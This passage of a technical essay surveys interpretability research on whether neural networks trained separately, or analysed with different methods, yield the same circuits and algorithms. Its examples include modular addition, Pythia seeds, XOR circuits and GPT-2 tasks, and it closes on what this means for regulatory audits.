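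In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a largely overlapping group, go further and claim that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They took the clock and the pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the neurons that process the result of attention. The points for all pairs of numbers should lie on a circle in a clock but fill a disc in a pizza, where midpoints lie at various distances from the center. Both networks had the disc, and the neurons in both responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report similar results for hundreds of circuits.

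They also prove a theorem about networks in which each neuron's input is the sum of two waves, one depending on the first number and one on the second, whose shifts follow the same distribution. If the shifts are always equal, the points form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case can produce a clock's circle. However, the theorem assumes that the two numbers' contributions are added, while a clock by definition multiplies them. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well this assumption fits real networks. The disc found in the network published as a clock is good evidence that the assumption fits that network.

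This evidence concerns an intermediate stage, while Zhong and colleagues also measured the output. If both networks carried out exactly the same steps, the supposed clock should also fail at certain differences when only one circle remains, but it did not. Perhaps the later layers in the two networks use the same disc differently, or the supposed clock is a pizza whose scores vary less. The asymmetric response to small changes does not settle this, because most such changes move a number to a position that no number has. Two networks can respond differently there and still process all 3,481 real pairs the same way.

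Whether the two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. At a general level they do, since both combine several circles to single out one answer. The evidence that their individual steps differ is now much weaker than it seemed in 2023. A claim that two language models use different algorithms would also need to specify the level of detail.

The dispute also leaves out many networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity and cites seven studies that found it. But only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for a circular arrangement, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, so some networks that failed it may have used imperfect circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated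 curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

### How the predictions of language models vary with the seed

Researchers have not reconstructed a complete algorithm for grammar in any language model the size of GPT-2, but they can compare training runs in other ways. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models give to the next token. They used five seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For two models with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

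$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose that after "the dog" one model gives "barks" a probability of 0.8 and "bark" 0.2, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both would choose the right verb on a minimal pair, but the divergence between them is about 0.09.

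The models did not simply become more alike as they improved:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models' predictions reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| About 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| About 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | The first use of context |
| After about 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | Better use of earlier text |

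Each model's predictions kept improving in the third phase, so the models were approaching the statistics of real text in different ways. The larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest hardly did, and by the end of training their predictions differed about as much as before training began.

Fehlauer and colleagues repeated the comparison on BLiMP, using only the relative probabilities of the two sentences in each pair, and found broadly the same phases. Small models with different seeds can therefore differ in how strongly they prefer the grammatical sentence, even if they give the same answers.

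Models trained from different seeds made more similar predictions when the next word was a function word than when it was a noun, verb or adjective. This is partly because function words are common, but the difference remained in an analysis that accounted for frequency. This is evidence that models converge on when to predict function words. Two models could still use a function word differently once it has appeared. For example, both might give "that" a high probability after "brian thought", while only one uses it to choose between "him" and "himself" later in the sentence.

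Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the phase in which models with different seeds grow apart lasts from roughly 0.5 to 4.2 billion tokens. In the central study, Yang and colleagues' models processed about 760 million words in total. If the amount of text determines when this phase occurs, their models stopped training while still growing apart. But the number of training steps may matter more, and Yang and colleagues repeated a small amount of text instead of using new text throughout.

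### The same kind of head in different places

Rivière and Trott repeated part of their study of ambiguous words on nine training runs of Pythia 14M that differed only in their random seed. For each run, they looked for the attention head with the most attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

In every run, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the models' handling of ambiguous words improved sharply at similar points. In Fehlauer and colleagues' results, the overall predictions of Pythia models were becoming less alike at that stage. Models can therefore acquire the same kind of head at the same time while their predictions diverge.

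The head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. If all six layers had been equally likely, the nine heads would have ended up in just two of them less than 0.1% of the time. This result is evidence that the runs converged on a narrow range of layers, though the exact layer varied.

Rivière and Trott take the variation as a sign that different mechanisms may support the same ability. They compare it to biological neural networks, in which circuits with different properties can produce nearly identical activity. However, they ran the inserted-word tests and ablations only on the main version of the model, not on the nine additional runs. The heads in layers 3 and 4 might do the same job, or some might only attend to the preceding word.

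Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so one could renumber the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 in about 479 million ways without changing its predictions. A difference in layer matters more, because a head in layer 4 receives vectors that have already passed through layer 3. But heads in different layers can still carry out the same step if the information required for it is available in both layers.

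*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four copies of a much smaller model, trained from different random seeds. The model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no feed-forward networks. The table lists the heads involved in continuing repeated text, such as predicting "cat" after a second "the" because "the cat" appeared earlier. Induction heads find the earlier occurrence, and they rely on first-layer heads that attend to the previous token. In each head's label, the number before the colon is the layer, counted from 0.

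| Seed | Attends to previous token | Attends to current token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The four models all differ in which numbered heads perform each function. If we ignore the numbering, seeds 1 and 4 both have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 both have one of each. All four models seem to use the same two-step procedure, though they differ in how many heads carry out each step.

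To compare the models as a whole, Wang and colleagues used a measure called susceptibility. It captures what happens to the prediction of a particular token when one slightly changes the weights of a single head:

$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,\text{change in overall error},\ \text{error on this token} - \text{overall error}\,\big]$$

$\chi$ is negative if changes to the head that make the model worse overall tend to hurt the prediction of this token even more, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. It is positive if those changes tend to help this token relative to the rest, in which case the head seems to make the prediction worse. With 16 heads, each token in its context gets 16 values of $\chi$.

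Wang and colleagues then drew maps that place tokens with similar numbers close together. The maps of the four models looked very similar. Tokens that begin words, tokens that end them and repeated sequences lay in corresponding regions, and tokens that follow a run of spaces formed a separate "fin" on each map. During training, however, the fin grew out of the main body in two of the models, while in the other two it first broke away and later rejoined it.

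Like the entropy of the function heads, these maps do not depend on how the heads are numbered. But the maps may be similar partly because the models were trained on the same text. In the model that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, a single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in susceptibility, and it mostly reflects whether the heads as a group support or oppose a token. Models trained on the same text might match in this respect even if their individual heads worked differently. The researchers also judged the resemblance largely by eye, and the method they used to draw the maps can distort distances between groups. Maps from models trained on different text would help show how much resemblance to expect without shared training data.

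To compare the function heads across seeds, researchers could first match heads that attend to the same words in the same sentences, regardless of layer or head number. They could then disable the matched heads in each model and check whether the models fail on the same BLiMP pairs. If disabling a layer 3 head in one model and its layer 4 match in another caused the same failures, the two heads would probably be doing the same job. If disabling heads with nearly identical attention patterns caused different failures, that would be a stronger reason to suspect different mechanisms than a difference in location.

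## Several explanations for one model

A test score does not show what a model would answer on sentences outside the test, or how it arrives at its answers. Researchers who look inside a model to learn how it works often find several good explanations of the same model, which makes it harder to tell whether two models differ.

### From scores to rules, and from rules to algorithms

Suppose a test of subject-verb agreement contains only sentences in which the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural. The test then covers two of the four possible combinations, and four different rules for choosing the verb get a perfect score:

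| First noun | Nearest noun | In the test | Match the first noun | Match the nearest noun | Plural if either is plural | Plural only if both are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | yes | singular | singular | singular | singular |
| plural | plural | yes | plural | plural | plural | plural |
| singular | plural | no | singular | plural | plural | singular |
| plural | singular | no | plural | singular | plural | singular |

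Each untested combination of features doubles the number of rules that fit. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a test that covered 1,000 of them would still leave $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, rules with a perfect score. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Adding test sentences on which the candidate rules disagree solves the problem.

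Even a complete list of a model's answers would not be enough to identify its algorithm. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, made this argument about people. Psychologists were debating whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson replied that behavior can only test a form of storage together with the processes that operate on it, and that different processes can make different forms of storage produce the same behavior.

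Two calculators, for example, can multiply powers of two in different ways and always display the same correct answer. To multiply 8 by 4, one stores both numbers and multiplies them to get 32. The other stores the exponents 3 and 2, adds them to get 5, and displays the value of $2^5$, which is also 32.

Anderson's proof generalizes this. Let $E$ turn an input into an internal representation, $T$ transform that representation, and $D$ turn the result into a response. If $f$ translates every representation into a different format without losing any distinctions, a second system can imitate the first by using

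$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

where $\circ$ means "applied after". Each $f^{-1}$ undoes the $f$ before it, so the responses are the same. In the example, $f$ takes a number to its exponent. The formula for $T^*$ looks cumbersome (translate back, multiply, translate again), but as Anderson points out, a simpler process may have the same effect. Here it is addition.

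Imitation fails if the second format loses a distinction that matters. A calculator that stored 8 and 4 the same way could not imitate the others. Behavior can therefore show that a system distinguishes between two inputs without showing how.

One reply is that timing and errors provide further evidence. If the stored result is off by one, the first calculator displays 31 or 33, but the second displays 16 or 64. Anderson answered that the imitating system can also match the timing of each step if its operations are fast enough, and nobody knew enough about the brain to rule that out. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, because differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

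Interventions narrow the choice further. Adding 1 to the stored 8 makes the first calculator show 36, while adding 1 to the stored 3 makes the second show 64. Anderson accepted that observing the brain directly could in principle settle the matter, but thought such evidence was unlikely to be found. In a neural network, researchers can read and change every internal value.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

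Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this access leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two algorithms for XOR are "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The network is small enough for researchers to try every possible circuit.

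They used three criteria from current research. The first, circuit error, is the share of inputs $x$ on which a circuit $S$, running without the rest of the network, gives a different answer from the full network $g$:

$$\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x) = g(x)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logical operation to each neuron and divides its activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. It is consistent if each neuron's value always follows from applying its assigned operation to the values of the neurons before it. One neuron can allow several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs, a and b, are 0, 0.8 when one of them is 1, and 1.6 when both are. The neuron computes "a or b" if the dividing line is at 0.5 and "a and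 b" if it is at 1.2.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often a network and a proposed algorithm give the same output after matching interventions. For the inputs 1 and 0, the first XOR algorithm has "a or b" = 1 and "a and b" = 0, so its output is 1. Replacing the value of "a and b" with its value for the inputs 1 and 1 changes the output to 0. The researcher then copies the activations of the matching neurons from the network's run on 1 and 1 into its run on 1 and 0, and checks whether the network's output also becomes 0. An accuracy of 1 means that the algorithm and the network agree after every such swap.

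None of the criteria singled out one explanation:

| Question | Criterion | Explanations that met it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | Circuit error | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | Consistency | About 536 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total |
| Where does the network carry out the steps of two given algorithms? | Interchange intervention accuracy | 159 locations, with at least one for each algorithm |

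When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

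These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with one superfluous neuron can count as two explanations, and Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two locations as incompatible explanations. The more serious finding is that both XOR algorithms they tried fitted the network perfectly on the strictest of the three tests, which uses the kind of intervention that easily separates the two calculators.

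### Different circuits in the same language model

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for several. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in the small GPT-2. They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between heads, feed-forward networks, input and output, and looked for small sets of connections that can perform a task with all the others set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

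On the task of working out whether Mary or John gets the drink, two sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1% of all the connections in at least one of the sets. On BLiMP, two sets with an overlap of 5.1% scored 96.8% and 92.6%. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active side by side in normal operation, unlike the backup heads, which take over only after an ablation.

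Their results suggest more shared structure than this conclusion implies. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, but these two shared 96, despite the penalty. In 20 searches on the Mary and John task, 11 connections appeared in every set, while chance would predict none. With those 11 connections alone, the model got over 90% of the sentences right.

The two sets are also unlikely to work independently in the intact model. Removing the smaller set leaves 1,193 of the larger set's 1,289 connections in place, but the remaining model gets only 46% of the sentences right. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the larger set works only when most of the model is switched off.

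How much the circuits overlap depends on what the search requires of them. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between two runs on the same task was 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token, so a stricter requirement seems to leave fewer alternative circuits.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

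Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits that look different but appear to be interchangeable. They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a simple copying task, in which the right continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

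Circuits for rare tokens had more connections than circuits for common ones, and many of the connections were different. Yet circuits found with tokens from one frequency band also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between bands also indicated that the circuits did the same thing. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the misleading difference in structure "phantom specialization".

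Such a negative result is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, the models had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and give a memorized answer. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference.

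In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about circuits for the Mary and John task in the small GPT-2. Mahale kept the task and model fixed and varied the method, using published options for choices such as how to score connections, what to replace them with and how to measure success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

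Mahale also checked whether two circuits succeed on the same sentences. On average they agreed, both right or both wrong, on 60% of them. But two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance, so the relevant measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits made their errors independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

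The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Two circuits could each get 95% of the sentences right and make their errors independently. They would then agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the sentences, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be 0. Either circuit could still replace the other without loss of accuracy. They would therefore pass a test of whether circuits work under each other's conditions but fail a test of whether they make the same mistakes.

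Many of Mahale's circuits also performed poorly. About a third had only ten connections, and accuracy in the smallest ones was barely above 50%. Circuits whose accuracy is near chance have little mechanism to share. Low accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with about 95% accuracy. Applying both kinds of test to the same circuits would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of test.

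### One task, several mechanisms

A model may also handle different examples of one task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks and looked for a circuit for each variant in the small GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. Their measure was faithfulness:

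$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{ablated})}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model's output favors the right answer over a wrong one, and the ablated model has none of its normal connections. A circuit that matches the full model has a faithfulness of 1.

In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In one task, the model read which object was in which box and then had to name the object in a particular box. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

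The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When a circuit works in only one direction, the mechanism for one variant may contain the mechanism for the other. On a copying task much like the one in the Pythia experiments, all nine pairs worked in both directions. The findings of Rai and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Changing how common the tokens are may leave the mechanism intact, while changing the sentence structure or the position of the answer sometimes alters it.

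The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they worked on each other's variants. The median overlap was 54% for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's variant and 45% for pairs in which neither did.

A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched Llama for a circuit using a mix of addition problems and questions about boxes, they found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit for all of BLiMP could also combine separate circuits for binding, agreement and other phenomena.

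### When separate groups of neurons have the same effect

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied individual neurons using questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France, then from France to its capital, Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step ("France" in this example). In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one in 28 of 32 cases, compared with none when the 12 neurons were chosen at random.

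Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets without a single neuron in common each reversed the preference:

| Model | Cases the full group reversed | Cases with two separate subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Finding two sufficient subsets of neurons does not necessarily mean the model has two mechanisms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so the number of sufficient subsets depends partly on how strongly the model preferred the right answer to begin with. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers that preference by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2.3, any five neurons can reverse it, and two groups of five need not share any neurons. If it starts at 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap, even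 though each neuron does the same thing as before.

The results fit this account. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so it needs to be confirmed on new questions.

### A baseline within each model

Two searches within a single GPT-2 can find circuits that overlap by only 5%. A 5% overlap between a circuit from a model trained on natural English and one from a model trained on shuffled function words is therefore not strong evidence that the models use different mechanisms. Before comparing two models, researchers need to measure how much the circuits found within each model differ from one another.

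This means repeating the search several times in each model and comparing three averages:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{S}_{AA} + \bar{S}_{BB}}{2} - \bar{S}_{AB}$$

$\bar{S}_{AA}$ is the average similarity between circuits from model A, $\bar{S}_{BB}$ is the same for model B, and $\bar{S}_{AB}$ is the average similarity between a circuit from A and one from B. Two invented cases show why the baseline matters:

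| | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Unstable search | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The similarity between the models is the same in both rows, but only the stable search gives a reason to think that they differ.

The repeated searches should vary every choice a reasonable researcher might have made differently, such as the search seed, the sentences and the type of ablation. Otherwise the baseline will make the circuits look more stable than they are. Rai and colleagues estimated a margin of error by resampling their test examples, which captures only part of this variation. The repeated searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues and by Chen, Jin and colleagues come closer to capturing all of it.

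Overlap between connections is unsuitable for comparing separately trained models because head numbers are arbitrary. One could match the heads first, or compare the circuits' behavior instead, for example by defining $S$ as the kappa between two circuits' answers to the same BLiMP pairs.

A claim about training conditions also requires the difference between conditions to exceed the difference between seeds. A permutation test can check this by regrouping the models in every possible way and counting how often the difference is as large as the real one. Six models, three from each condition, can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1. With four models per condition, there are 35 ways and the minimum is about 0.03. Yang and colleagues trained three models per condition. Searching each model 20 times would describe those models better but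 would not add any models to the test.

Two further controls would make the result easier to interpret. The measure should detect a known difference, for instance between models that follow the linear and the hierarchical rule for forming questions. It should also show less similarity between circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows why this second control matters. In its five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, circuits made of whole components were similar from one example to the next, but disabling the circuit for one task damaged an unrelated task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit did. Two models could therefore have similar circuits merely because both contain components that nearly every task requires.

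### Explanations as evidence in audits

The choice of circuit could matter outside research if companies use circuits to explain their systems to regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who examined the same model would file compatible accounts.

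A fixed set of rules turned each of the 7,561 circuits into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. The most common statement, which 41.1% of the circuits produced, attributed the behavior to many components concentrated in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. If $n_c$ of $N$ circuits produce statement $c$, the probability that two circuits chosen at random produce different statements is

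$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The disagreement rate was 73.2%. It would fall to 59.4% if all analysts used the same measure of success. When the statement mentioned only the layers and Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate was still 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the real circuits carry some information.

Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a statement should list the defensible ways of analyzing the model and report what share lead to the same statement. The loosest standard Mahale considers requires a share of at least 80%. Regulators would not have to choose the correct method, but someone would still have to decide which methods are defensible. A circuit with ten connections that barely outperforms guessing probably should not count. Requiring larger circuits would not be enough, because all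 the circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, and so did random circuits of that size.

The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, so its percentages may not apply to other systems. But the concern about relying on one explanation extends beyond this study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research and its uses for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the research's risks. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against treating a single circuit as the model's mechanism and suggest keeping only connections that appear in most of the repeated searches. Chen, Jin and colleagues still regard circuits as meaningful, but see each as one of many possible accounts.

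Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond. One is to apply stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. The other response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and judge each one by whether it helps people predict and control the model.

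An auditor can apply the second standard without knowing which circuit is the right one. Suppose a developer claims that a model uses the word "that" to identify the start of a clause. The auditor can test this by trying new sentences, such as the one about Rebecca's brother, and by removing "that". If the claim predicts the model's answers on many such sentences, the auditor has evidence about the cue the model uses, even if two analysts would draw its circuit differently.
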